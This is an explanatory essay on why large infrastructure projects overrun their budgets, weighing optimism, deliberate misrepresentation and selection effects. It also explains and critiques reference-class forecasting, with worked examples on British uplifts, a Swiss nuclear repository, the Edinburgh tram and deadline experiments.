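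The two sides also disagree about *scope changes*, or alterations to what a project includes. Builders of the Blue Line light railway in Los Angeles added safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences after the original estimate. Comparing the cost of the improved railway with the forecast for the basic one is arguably unfair. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that such additions are so common that planners should allow for them, and that promoters sometimes leave out necessary items to make a project look cheap.

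Both arguments can be right, even about the same railway. If a crossing was always going to need safety gates, the original forecast should have included them, but the city may have chosen to add a better sidewalk later. The overrun percentages include both as extra cost. To separate them, a researcher would have to estimate what the original design would have cost to build and decide which additions the planners should have foreseen.

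## Are overruns caused by error, misrepresentation or selection?

Planners whose projects go over budget may have been honest but too optimistic, as students are about when they will finish their essays. Promoters may have published a lower cost than they expected in order to win approval. Overruns may also occur without anyone being biased. A government that estimates the cost of many proposals and builds the ones that look cheapest will tend to pick those whose cost its estimators happened to underestimate.

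These explanations lead to different predictions. If planners are optimistic, their private forecasts should match the published ones, and their errors should shrink when they learn quickly and often how projects turn out. If promoters misrepresent costs, their private forecasts should be higher than the published ones, and the gap should be widest where a low figure helps win funding. If selection is the cause, estimates should be right on average across all proposals, including the rejected ones, and overruns should be larger when a smaller share of proposals is accepted.

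### What forecasters admit

The most direct evidence of strategic misrepresentation comes from Martin Wachs's interviews with officials, consultants and planners involved in American public transport schemes, several of which Flyvbjerg retells. One young planner had estimated that a light-rail extension would carry two to three thousand passengers a day. An elected county supervisor told her to revise the forecast to twelve to fifteen thousand, which he thought he needed for a federal grant. When she refused, he asked her superior to take her off the project. Another planner repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician. When the finished project did worse than the published forecasts, the politician told the press that his staff had made a big mistake.

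Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi heard similar accounts in Britain. A local planner told them that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, because "high costs reduce the chances of national funding". A project manager thought that most decent consultants would reject an obviously bad project but had an incentive to keep doubtful ones going.

People rarely admit in public to deliberately understating costs. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, did so in a 2013 newspaper column that Flyvbjerg quotes. He wrote that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment", and that nothing would be approved if people knew the real cost from the start.

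These accounts show that some forecasters deliberately understate costs, but not how many do so or how much of the average overrun they cause. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim in 2002 to have conclusively proved that lying was the main cause. Planners interviewed about a failed forecast might also rather say they knew it was wrong at the time than admit they made a mistake.

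### Why a promoter would understate costs

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) explains misrepresentation as a *principal-agent problem*. A principal engages an agent to act for them, but the agent has their own interests and often knows more than the principal.

In their example, a local government wants a road tunnel and asks the state government to pay. This creates three levels of principal and agent. Taxpayers rely on the state government to spend their money well, but its politicians may want to win the next election or leave a monument. The state government relies on the local government for accurate forecasts, but the local government is competing with other places for the same money. The local government relies on planners and contractors, who want to please their client and win more work.

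Five conditions make deception more likely at each level:

- The agent gains from something that the principal doesn't want.
- The agent has information that the principal lacks.
- The principal is more averse to risk, so the agent plays the risks down.
- The agent has a shorter time horizon. A typical election term is four years, while a large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening.
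- Responsibility is so widely shared that nobody can be blamed for a bad outcome.

Contractors who expect to renegotiate have a further reason to bid low. If they know that the client will want changes, they can win with an unrealistically low price and overcharge for the changes later.

The same article predicts when optimism or deception will dominate, depending on how well forecasters can learn and whether they gain from misleading people.

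| | Frequent, clear feedback | Rare or unclear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Little to gain from misleading** | Weather forecasts: little bias | Owners of small new businesses: optimism |
| **Something to gain from misleading** | Release dates for computer games: deception | Large railways: both |

Comparing railways with roads seems to support this account. Cost overruns on railways are about twice as large as on roads. Rail projects typically compete for discretionary grants, whereas road agencies often receive a block of money to divide among their own projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" were a main stated cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25 per cent of the rail projects and none of the road projects in a study of 234 projects.

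But road builders also get more practice, so optimism could explain part of the difference in overruns. Selection could too, because grant competitions reject many proposals, and the winners are likely to include some with unusually low estimates. The stated causes are better evidence of deception than the overruns are, although these causes depend on what people were willing to report.

### How honest estimates produce overruns

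Suppose a city is choosing between ten designs for a bridge. Each would really cost 100, but the city doesn't know this. Its engineers estimate each cost independently and without bias, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The average of all ten estimates will be close to 100, but the city picks the design with the lowest. The lowest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so:

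average lowest estimate = 100 − 1.54 × 10 = 84.6

overrun = 100 / 84.6 − 1 ≈ 18 per cent

The bridge will almost certainly cost more than its estimate, even though the engineers were honest and not biased towards optimism. It avoids an overrun only if all ten estimates are too high, which happens about one time in a thousand.

| Designs compared | Average lowest estimate | Overrun from that average | Chance of an overrun |
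|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 94.4 | 6% | 75% |
| 3 | 91.5 | 9% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 88.4 | 13% | 97% |
| 10 | 84.6 | 18% | 99.9% |

With only three designs, the chosen one overruns 87.5 per cent of the time, close to the 86 per cent of projects that overran in Flyvbjerg's 2002 transport sample. The match is a coincidence, but the example shows that a large majority of projects can overrun without any optimism or deceit.

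*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the option that looks best should expect to be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) confirmed after fixing an error in the original simulations. Suppose the true costs of the ten designs also follow a bell curve around 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest estimate now averages 78.2, and the chosen design costs 89.1 on average, an overrun of 14 per cent. Even with the overrun, the city pays about 11 less on average than it would for a design picked at random.

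Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the curse with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what is known about the options in general. This moves each estimate towards the average, and moves it further if the estimates are unreliable. In the second example, where the errors vary as much as the true costs, each estimate should move halfway, which takes 78.2 to 89.1. In the first example, the designs all have the same true cost, so every estimate should move all the way to 100.

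Buyers of software face the same problem when they choose between bids. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a research review, describes a "winner's curse" in which the most competitive bid wins instead of the most realistic one. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The winning software firm bears the loss if the price is fixed, but the client pays if the firm can charge extra for changes.

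Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) tested whether selection could produce overruns as large as those on real transport projects. They took 461 road and rail proposals from Sweden and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added unbiased random errors and chose the 100 proposals with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. Costs overran by about 15 per cent on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, and by about 30 per cent when the standard deviation was 50 per cent. The average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50 per cent, so selection could account for many of them.

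Selection can explain overruns only if estimates influence which projects go ahead. Some studies of Swedish and Norwegian roads have found little or no sign that benefit-cost ratios influenced that choice. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer that cost almost always matters because money is scarce, and that planners drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate.

### Does one-sided error rule out honest mistakes?

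In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest mistakes would be split more evenly between overestimates and underestimates, and would shrink as forecasters learned. But most projects overran, and the researchers found no improvement over 70 years. They accepted that optimism could produce this pattern, but did not find it credible that a whole profession would keep deceiving itself for so long, so they concluded that lying was the best explanation.

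The data show that the forecasts for completed projects were biased rather than randomly wrong. The inference that promoters lied is much weaker. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that selection biases the forecasts of chosen projects even if forecasts are unbiased across all candidates. This bias can persist for generations because each new budget involves another selection. Eliasson and Fosgerau wrote that they could refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, because promoters may still be lying.

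Honest forecasts can also be too low because costs are skewed, with some projects' costs rising far more than the rest. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 Swedish projects through successive national plans. A project's estimated cost rose by almost 60 per cent on average between its first inclusion in a plan and the point when it was ready to start. But for half of the projects the estimate rose by 20 per cent or less, and the most common change was close to zero. Eliasson infers that early estimates reflect the most likely cost. Such estimates are too low on average because the large increases raise the average above the most likely cost. A schedule built from typical durations is too short for the same reason.

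The lack of improvement is weak evidence of lying, because planners of big projects have little chance to learn. Someone who forecasts a railway's cost may have changed jobs by the time it opens. According to Eliasson, final reports on Swedish projects may list reasons for higher costs but rarely, if ever, show how much each one added. Even the 2009 article on delusion and deception states that people learn when they often face similar problems and soon find out the results. Planners of large infrastructure projects seldom get either, so honest optimism could last for decades.

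Flyvbjerg has since given optimism a larger role. In 2002 he and his colleagues rejected it as a primary cause, but in 2021 Flyvbjerg and Bester listed overconfidence and the planning fallacy alongside strategic misrepresentation as root causes. They also conceded that selection could bias their data even if the original estimates were "honest and balanced". The pattern of overruns was much the same in both articles, which suggests that it can't show which explanation is right.

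Selection doesn't explain everything either. If governments chose roads for their high estimated benefits and low estimated costs, traffic should have been below forecast on average, but on Flyvbjerg's 183 roads it was slightly above. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that road planners are generally optimistic or dishonest. Something that affects costs more than traffic, such as later design changes, may partly explain the overruns.

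### Bad ground and bigger plans

Engineers and managers usually give more concrete reasons. The head of a large infrastructure company told Flyvbjerg and Bester that a high-speed railway had gone over budget because construction took longer than planned, the tunnellers met unexpected geology, and prices rose faster than expected. Flyvbjerg and Bester replied that the root cause was optimism about all three, unless someone had deliberately misrepresented them.

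This is a good reply if planners regularly leave out a known risk. Suppose bad ground affects one tunnel in five and adds 50 per cent to its cost. Nobody can say in advance which tunnel it will be, but budgets should include 10 per cent for it on average. But the reply makes optimism almost impossible to disprove when it is applied to a single project, because a tunnel that hit bad ground would still overrun by about 36 per cent even if its budget had included the right allowance.

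Some costs also rise because people change what they are building. Flyvbjerg's critics Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui stress such changes, and Eliasson describes how they accumulate in Sweden. Local people can see the value of a better station, but nobody knows which other project will lose money to pay for it. Managers have little reason to look for savings while a project is within its estimate. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation is essential can demand additions because they know the government rarely cancels a project once it is in the national plan.

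Eliasson calls this early commitment "lock-in" and considers it the fundamental problem. The final costs of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022 averaged only 4 per cent above the estimates at the formal go-ahead, but by the time of the go-ahead the government had usually been committed in practice for years. He doubts that the Swedish Transport Administration misrepresents costs systematically, since its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects, though he accepts that outside promoters have a motive to understate costs. He is not neutral about the administration, because he works for it as well as for a university.

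### The case for not knowing

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating a project's difficulty can be useful. He thought people also underestimate their ability to solve problems, so if they saw only the difficulties clearly, they would never start. Hirschman called this the *hiding hand* because it hides difficulties that people turn out to be able to overcome. He drew on an earlier study by John Sawyer of canals, railways and roads whose builders had greatly underestimated both the cost and the demand.

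Flyvbjerg objects that these examples were few and chosen for their success. Hirschman studied 11 projects and told a colleague that he had deliberately emphasized unexpected successes. Sawyer openly left out failures. Flyvbjerg also points to harm that budgets leave out. The Sydney Opera House began with a deliberately low budget, and the later dispute over the project drove out its architect, Jørn Utzon, and ended his chances of designing other buildings of that stature.

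In 2016 Flyvbjerg tested the hiding hand on a large sample. If it were typical, planners would underestimate benefits at least as much as costs. Flyvbjerg and Bester report that the data strongly contradicted this (p < 0.0001), and that in their own sample higher benefits usually did not offset cost overruns.

This is strong evidence that planners can't count on unexpected benefits to rescue a project, but weaker evidence against Hirschman's broader claim. The benefits in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data are usually those of the first year, while Hirschman was interested in how people solve problems, and the benefits of that may take much longer to appear. A project can also miss its forecasts and still be worth building. If a dam is forecast to return $3 for every dollar spent but costs 50 per cent more than planned, it still returns $2 for every dollar. To test whether ignorance helps, a researcher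 would need to find good projects that governments rejected because of accurate forecasts, and weigh them against the bad ones rejected for the same reason.

### What would settle it, and why it matters

A second estimate, made after a project has been chosen, would help separate the explanations. In the bridge example, new engineers who had not seen the first estimates would put the chosen design at 100 on average, because their errors would have played no part in the choice. If second estimates of real projects were also too low, selection could not be the whole explanation, and shared optimism would be more likely. Researchers could test for misrepresentation by asking promoters' staff for confidential forecasts, paying them for accuracy, and comparing these forecasts with the published figures.

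The Swedish estimates rose after selection and ended up nearly right, which looks like the result of such a test. But the designs also changed, so the rise reflects both corrected errors and bigger projects. Researchers could separate the two by having the new engineers estimate the cost of the original design.

Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest another test that needs data only on completed projects. If selection contributes to overruns and errors are added to the true value, forecasts should be most inflated for the projects that turn out worst. But misrepresentation could produce the same pattern, because the promoters of a poor project have to exaggerate more to get it approved.

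The distinction also affects whether governments should trust cost-benefit analysis. Flyvbjerg calls the usual result "survival of the unfittest", because the projects that look best on paper are often those with the largest errors. Eliasson and Fosgerau found that even with very noisy estimates, the 100 chosen projects had much better true benefit-cost ratios than a random selection. Both can be right, because random errors make a ranking less reliable but still better than chance, whereas promoters who exaggerate most about the worst projects could make it worse than chance.

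If misrepresentation causes overruns, the remedy is to change incentives. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend that local authorities share the cost of overruns and that private investors put up at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee. Flyvbjerg and Bester want to reward forecasters who are right and punish those who are wrong. But if selection caused the error, punishing forecasters would be unfair. In the bridge example, the engineer punished would be honest 999 times in a thousand, and the other engineers would soon learn to pad their estimates.

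If selection causes overruns, the remedy is to rely less on uncertain early estimates. Adding the same percentage to every estimate would make the total budget more realistic but wouldn't change how the projects rank. Eliasson recommends investigating more projects than the government can build and cancelling those that become too expensive. He argues that this is the right remedy whatever causes the overruns, but that is true only if the later estimates are honest and realistic, because a project whose promoters can hide its true cost until construction starts would pass every review.

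An outside check of the early estimates guards against more of these problems. An independent reviewer has no stake in approval and no part in the first estimator's chance errors, but may still share the planners' optimism. Norway introduced such checks, and Eliasson credits them with greatly reducing overruns there.

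## How does reference-class forecasting work and does it improve forecasts?

In *reference-class forecasting*, an independent reviewer checks whether a budget is realistic by looking at how similar projects turned out, then adjusts the estimate accordingly. The reviewer doesn't have to explain why those projects overran or foresee what will go wrong with this one. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi turned it into a procedure for British transport projects in 2004.

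### From past overruns to a budget

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of completed projects. It should be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that the projects are truly comparable with the new one.
2. Establish how the outcomes of those projects were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

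The British version simplified the third step by assuming that a new project was as risky as the others in its class. The planner only had to decide what risk of overrun was acceptable and look up the matching *uplift*, the percentage to add to the estimate. For example, 80 per cent of the 172 roads in the British class had overrun by no more than 32 per cent. A planner willing to accept a 20 per cent risk of overrun on a new road therefore added 32 per cent.

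| Project type (2004 values) | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk | Uplift for a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 68% |

A road estimated at £100 million needed a budget of £115 million for a 50 per cent risk of overrun and £145 million for a 10 per cent risk. A railway with the same estimate needed £140 million and £168 million. (Flyvbjerg's own example of a £300 million metro contains a slip. He gives the budget for a 20 per cent risk as £504 million, but that is the figure for a 10 per cent risk. The correct one is £471 million.)

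From August 2004, local authorities seeking British government funding for transport projects had to use these uplifts. They are now of historical interest, and the Department for Transport's current guidance gives the values for British projects today. The uplifts were meant for estimates made when the decision to build was taken. More can go wrong after an earlier estimate, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues noted in their 2009 article on delusion and deception that the Department set higher uplifts for projects at an earlier stage.

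The right uplift depends on whether the funder can cover an overrun. For a single project with no access to extra money, Flyvbjerg recommends an uplift large enough to keep the risk of overrun low. For an investor with many projects, he suggests an uplift that leaves a 50 per cent risk of overrun, because savings on some projects can pay for overruns on others.

But an investor who follows this advice will probably run short. The uplift for a 50 per cent risk is the median overrun, and the mean is higher because the worst projects exceed the median by more than the best ones fall below it. In Flyvbjerg's slightly different sample of 167 roads, the mean overrun was 20.4 per cent. If that is also the average for new roads, a government that builds a hundred of them, each estimated at £100 million, should expect to pay about £12 billion.

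| Uplift on each road | Total budget for 100 roads | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | £10.0 billion | £2.0 billion short |
| 15% (50% risk for each road) | £11.5 billion | £0.5 billion short |
| 20.4% (mean overrun) | £12.0 billion | breaks even |
| 32% (20% risk for each road) | £13.2 billion | £1.2 billion left over |
| 45% (10% risk for each road) | £14.5 billion | £2.5 billion left over |

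The gap matters more for bridges and tunnels, where the 2004 uplift for a 50 per cent risk of overrun was 23 per cent but the mean overrun in Flyvbjerg's data was 34 per cent. A ministry that wants its total budget to be unbiased should add the mean overrun. If it instead adds enough to make each project unlikely to exceed its own budget, it will set aside much more money in total than it expects to need.

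### Using what is known about the project

The uplifts ignore everything about a road except its type and its original estimate. A five-step version of the method, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues set out in the 2009 article, also uses the forecaster's judgement of the particular project. The forecaster chooses a class and establishes its distribution as before, then predicts intuitively where the new project will fall in it. The fourth step is to estimate how reliable such predictions are, as a correlation *r* between predictions and outcomes. In the fifth, the forecaster moves the prediction towards the class average:

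corrected forecast = class average + r × (intuitive forecast − class average)

In the article's example, a planner predicts that a railway will cost $4 billion. Railways in the reference class cost $7 billion on average, and the planner's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with actual costs:

corrected forecast = 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion

If r were 0, the planner's judgement would have no predictive value and the forecast would be the class average of $7 billion. If r were 1, the forecast would stay at the predicted $4 billion.

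The best way to estimate r is to compare the planner's earlier predictions with what happened. Few planners have such a record, so they may have to judge how predictable railway costs are compared with, say, road or bridge costs. The projects must also be of similar size, or the planner should compare costs per kilometre. Otherwise the formula will pull the forecast for a short railway towards the cost of a long one.

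The correction can make individual forecasts more accurate, which a uniform uplift does only to a limited extent. Suppose that the intuitive forecasts are right on average and vary as much as the actual costs do. The typical error of each method, as a share of the standard deviation of costs in the class, is then as follows. (The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

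| Reliability of the intuitive forecast (r) | Class average alone | Intuitive forecast alone | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

When r is below 0.5, a planner would do better to use the class average than the intuitive forecast. Combining the two is better still, though at an r of 0.3 the gain over the class average alone is small. When r is very high, the intuitive forecast needs little correction.

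However, the formula removes only part of a forecaster's optimism because it is designed for unreliable forecasts, although Flyvbjerg and colleagues present it as a correction for optimism. Suppose the planner's forecasts for railways in this class averaged $5 billion, while the railways cost an average of $7 billion. A forecast of $4 billion is then only $1 billion below the planner's average. If forecasts and costs vary equally, the planner should expect a cost of 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 5), or $6.4 billion. The published formula gives $5.2 billion, which is still $1.2 billion too low.

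The formula can even make an optimistic forecast worse. If the same planner predicts $9 billion for a difficult route, the formula lowers this to $8.2 billion, although the planner's record suggests a cost of about $9.4 billion. Forecasters with a record of their own errors should therefore correct for their average bias as well as their unreliability.

### Which projects belong in the class?

Someone writing a psychology textbook could look up how long it takes to write a book, a textbook or a psychology textbook. These classes may give different answers, and the method doesn't determine which is right. This is the *reference-class problem*. A planner who dislikes one class can argue for another, so the forecast can still be too optimistic.

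A forecast for a Swiss nuclear waste repository shows how much can depend on the choice of reference class. For *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), the consultancy Oxford Global Projects looked for projects comparable with the planned deep underground repository. It began with 87 waste stores and research facilities but found usable cost figures for only 22 stores. It then added 194 nuclear reactors, which made up 90 per cent of the resulting class.

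The median overrun in the class was 67 per cent, so a budget with a 50 per cent risk of overrun would be about 14 billion Swiss francs. Reducing the risk to 20 per cent would require an uplift of 202 per cent, for a budget of about 25 billion. The most recent official estimate was 12 billion.

The analysts combined the waste stores with the reactors because their overruns did not differ significantly. They left out underground mines because mines as a group had significantly lower overruns. But there were only 11 stores of high-level waste, with a median overrun of 40 per cent, and 11 stores of less radioactive waste, with a median of 73 per cent. With so few projects, a statistical test could easily miss a real difference. The shallower mines did not differ significantly from either kind of store, so a comparison with the stores alone would not have excluded those mines.

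The published budgets imply an original estimate of about 8.3 billion francs. Applying the median overrun of each possible class to this estimate gives very different budgets:

| Reference class | Projects | Median overrun | Budget for a 50% risk (billion francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines more than 300 metres deep | 20 | 0% | about 8 |
| Shallower underground mines | 11 | 33% | about 11 |
| Stores for high-level waste | 11 | 40% | about 12 |
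| Nuclear reactors | 194 | 68% | about 14 |
| Stores for less radioactive waste | 11 | 73% | about 14 |

If the analysts had used only the stores for high-level waste, their middle forecast would have been about the same as the official estimate. They had reason to want a larger class, since the median of 11 projects is very uncertain, but the larger class is mostly evidence about reactors. The Swiss foundation that commissioned the study had already called for a bigger safety margin, so it had an interest in a high forecast. This is a reason to publish the results for every plausible class, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

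The official estimate looks less safe when we consider the risk of a very large overrun. The responsible Swiss bodies had recommended contingencies of between 23 and 46 per cent. Even 46 per cent would have covered the overrun on fewer than half of the 216 nuclear projects, and the worst 5 per cent of those projects overran by more than 427 per cent. Twenty-two waste stores are far too few to show whether storage projects are as prone to extreme overruns.

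A small reference class gives only an approximate risk, even if it is well chosen. Flyvbjerg and Cowi's rail class contained 46 projects. If these were a random sample, a budget intended to have a 20 per cent risk of overrun could have an actual risk of anywhere from about 8 to 32 per cent. For the 172 road projects, the range would be about 14 to 26 per cent. The 57 per cent uplift for rail at a 20 per cent risk is therefore also approximate.

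Some of the British categories were broad for lack of data. The uplift for motorways also applied to cycle paths and bus lanes. IT systems had no distribution, only a range of uplifts from 10 to 200 per cent taken from an earlier review. A £10 million IT project could need a budget of anywhere from £11 million to £30 million, a range too wide to be of much use to its managers.

### Old projects and unique projects

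A project can enter a reference class only after it is finished, so a class for large railways may consist mostly of projects designed 10 or 20 years ago. Their age matters less if forecasting has not improved since then, as Flyvbjerg found for transport projects. Oxford Global Projects at first considered only first-generation reactors for its class, but added later ones after finding that reactor overruns had not fallen over time either.

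Using the method also changes how later data should be interpreted. The 2004 uplifts came from projects whose budgets did not include them. If planners later compare the final costs of new roads with budgets that include the uplift, they may find that the average overrun is close to zero. If they conclude that roads no longer need an uplift, they will bring the old bias back. To avoid this, they need to record the estimate before the uplift as well as the final budget.

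Past projects can inform a forecast for a project with unusual features, because every project in the reference class has some too. Managers often object that theirs is unique and can't be compared with others. Flyvbjerg points out that most projects are new to the people managing them but use familiar technology. A city may never have built a metro, though many other cities have. He expects the method to help most in such cases, because the managers have no experience of their own to correct their optimism.

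Flyvbjerg would let planners use a lower uplift than the standard one only if there is evidence that they are significantly better at estimating costs than the people who planned the earlier projects. If the evidence shows that they are worse, they should use a higher uplift. A good risk analysis may count as evidence, but confidence in the project does not.

The Swiss repository can more reasonably be called unique than most projects, because its design has no adequate precedent. A reference class of reactors and simpler stores may still indicate how badly nuclear engineers estimate costs, but it can't reveal problems that occur only in a deep repository. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the historical record.

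### Unbiased budgets and accurate forecasts

Adding the average overrun to every estimate removes the bias from a set of budgets, but forecasts for single projects can still be very inaccurate. The average overrun and standard deviation that Flyvbjerg published in 2005 are enough to calculate how much the typical error would fall. The errors below are percentages of the original estimate, and large misses again get more weight.

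| Project type | Typical error before correction | Typical error after adding the mean overrun | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 36% | 30% | 17% |
| Rail | 59% | 38% | 35% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 71% | 62% | 12% |

Rail forecasts improve most because a large part of their error is bias. For bridges and tunnels, most of the error comes from differences between projects, which a uniform uplift can't correct. New projects would probably benefit slightly less than these figures suggest, because the calculation sets and tests the correction on the same projects.

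Applying the same percentage uplift to all roads doesn't change how they rank by cost, but the correction can change the choice between a road and a railway because railways get a larger uplift. With the 2004 uplifts for a 50 per cent risk of overrun, a road estimated at £100 million needed a budget of £115 million, while a railway estimated at £90 million needed £126 million.

### The first forecast and its outcome

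The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the basic cost and found that a budget of £357 million would have a 50 per cent risk of overrun, and a budget of £400 million a 20 per cent risk.

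Arup thought even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for the final decision to build and the project was still at an early stage. It also considered whether the promoters' risk management was good enough to justify a smaller uplift, but found little evidence that it was.

The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. If the line that opened is comparable with the one Arup reviewed, it cost nearly twice the promoters' estimate and 57 per cent more than Arup's higher figure. Arup's forecasts were closer to the final cost than the promoters' estimate, as any moderately higher figure would have been. They correctly indicated to the Scottish Parliament that the promoters' estimate was too low, but they were also too low.

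One overrun doesn't refute the method. If planners set every budget at a 20 per cent risk of overrun, one project in five should exceed its budget even when the uplifts are right. Researchers need results from many projects to test the uplifts. Out of 20 independent projects with such budgets, about four should overrun. If eight or more did, the uplifts would probably be too small, because correct uplifts would lead to that many overruns only about 3 per cent of the time.

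Flyvbjerg also cites psychological experiments as evidence that the outside view makes forecasts more accurate. In one, new college students expected on average to do better than 84 per cent of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average rating was 20 per cent lower. The second group was more realistic as a whole, since most students can't rank that far above the rest. But the comparison doesn't show whether individual students predicted their own results more accurately. The students also weren't forecasting a project, and nobody gave them a distribution of past outcomes.

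### Testing the method on personal deadlines

Individuals rarely have a database of completed projects, but they can try to remember a few. Friesdorf tested whether this was enough in four experiments with 1,425 participants. Each participant named a real project with a deadline in the next few weeks and predicted when they would finish it. After the deadline, the researchers contacted the participants they could still reach and asked when they had finished.

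In the first of the four experiments, one group of students simply made a prediction. Another group made an initial prediction, listed five or six similar past projects, and recalled how much earlier or later than predicted they had finished each one. The survey software then showed them the average difference and advised them to base their final prediction on it unless they had better information.

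Students who used this method predicted they would finish an average of 1.2 days before the deadline, compared with 2.1 days in the control group. Two other groups recalled how close to the deadline they had finished past projects, but their predictions were not significantly later than the control group's. Friesdorf suggests that comparing past results with past predictions makes people notice that their predictions were wrong. The second experiment did not confirm that this comparison worked better.

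The main results of the four experiments are below. In the last two, the figures for reference-class forecasting combine several versions of the procedure.

| Experiment | Predicted finish, days before deadline: control | Predicted finish: reference class | Actual finish compared with prediction: control | Actual finish: reference class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 days late | 0.4 days late |
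| Second | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 days late | 0.5 days early |
| Third | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 days late | 0.2 days late |
| Fourth | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 days late | 0.4 days early |

The method made predictions less optimistic in three of the four experiments, with the weakest effect in the third. It may also have overcorrected somewhat, since participants in the second and fourth experiments finished slightly earlier than they had predicted. Friesdorf estimates that it reduced the average bias by about half a day across all four experiments.

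In the second experiment, later predictions explain less than half of the reduction in average bias. The rest comes from earlier finishing times. Participants who used the method reported finishing 1.9 days before the deadline, compared with 0.9 days in the control group. Thinking about past lateness may have made people start sooner, but the finishing times were self-reported, and the difference could be due to chance variation in who answered the follow-up.

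People also may not have used their past results as the method intends. Participants in the second experiment recalled finishing past projects an average of 0.8 days earlier than predicted. If they had followed this record, they would have predicted earlier dates, but they predicted later ones. Friesdorf considers several explanations, including that participants misread the average they were shown or guessed what the researchers wanted.

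One group in the fourth experiment adjusted in the right direction but too far. Its members recalled finishing past projects about half a day late, and the survey showed each of them their own average. They then made their predictions 1.2 days later, moving them from 1.7 days before the deadline to 0.5 days before it.

In the fourth experiment, reference-class forecasting reduced optimism without making individual predictions reliably more accurate. The published averages and standard deviations imply a typical error of 2.5 days in one control group and 2.1 in another, compared with 2.1 to 2.6 days in the four groups that used the method. The correlations between predicted and actual finishing times were 0.44 and 0.33 in the control groups and ranged from 0.09 to 0.50 in the others. Linking past experience to the task had a similar effect in the Waterloo tutorial study.

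These experiments are a hard test of the method, because the participants had only their memories of a few projects. A person who recorded predicted and actual finishing dates for a year would have better data and might get better results. Calendar and task-management apps could collect such records automatically. Friesdorf also suggests trying the method on people with serious, lasting underestimation problems, who have more bias to correct than these participants did.

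### When people respond to the uplift

A more generous budget can also make a project more expensive. Flyvbjerg cites a construction saying that reserves will be spent because they are there. If contractors know that a road estimated at £100 million has a budget of £132 million, they have less reason to keep the cost at £110 million. The final cost may then match the budget, and the forecast will look accurate because it helped cause the extra spending. So a fall in overruns after a government introduces uplifts does not by itself show that its forecasts have improved. The government should also check whether similar projects have become more expensive.

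Flyvbjerg recommends combining uplifts with tight contracts and careful cost control. In 2006, the Department for Transport proposed funding rules that would also have made local authorities share the cost of overruns. A project would receive an additional risk allowance equal to half its uplift, but the authority would have to pay at least half of any spending from the allowance and all spending beyond it.

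For example, a road with an estimate of £100 million and an uplift of 15 per cent has a budget of £115 million and an additional allowance of £7.5 million. If the road costs £125 million, the authority pays at least £3.75 million of the first £7.5 million above the budget, and all of the remaining £2.5 million. It therefore pays at least £6.25 million of the £10 million overrun, which gives it a good reason to control costs.

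Promoters determined to win approval can also lower their estimates to offset the uplift. Flyvbjerg argues that reference-class forecasting bypasses deliberate misrepresentation because it relies on actual outcomes, but an uplift is a percentage of the promoter's own estimate. A promoter who knows that the government will add 15 per cent can submit an estimate of £87 million for a road that an honest planner would put at £100 million, and the budget after the uplift will be about £100 million instead of £115 million. If many promoters do this, the old uplifts will be too small.

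A reviewer can make this harder by comparing the estimate with the actual cost per kilometre of similar roads, which the promoter can't change. Flyvbjerg doubts that promoters will use the method honestly when low estimates help them win funding, and wants independent bodies to review the forecasts. The reviewers also need to choose the reference class themselves, because a promoter could be selective about which past projects to include.

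## How can a human forecast become an AI agent's reward?

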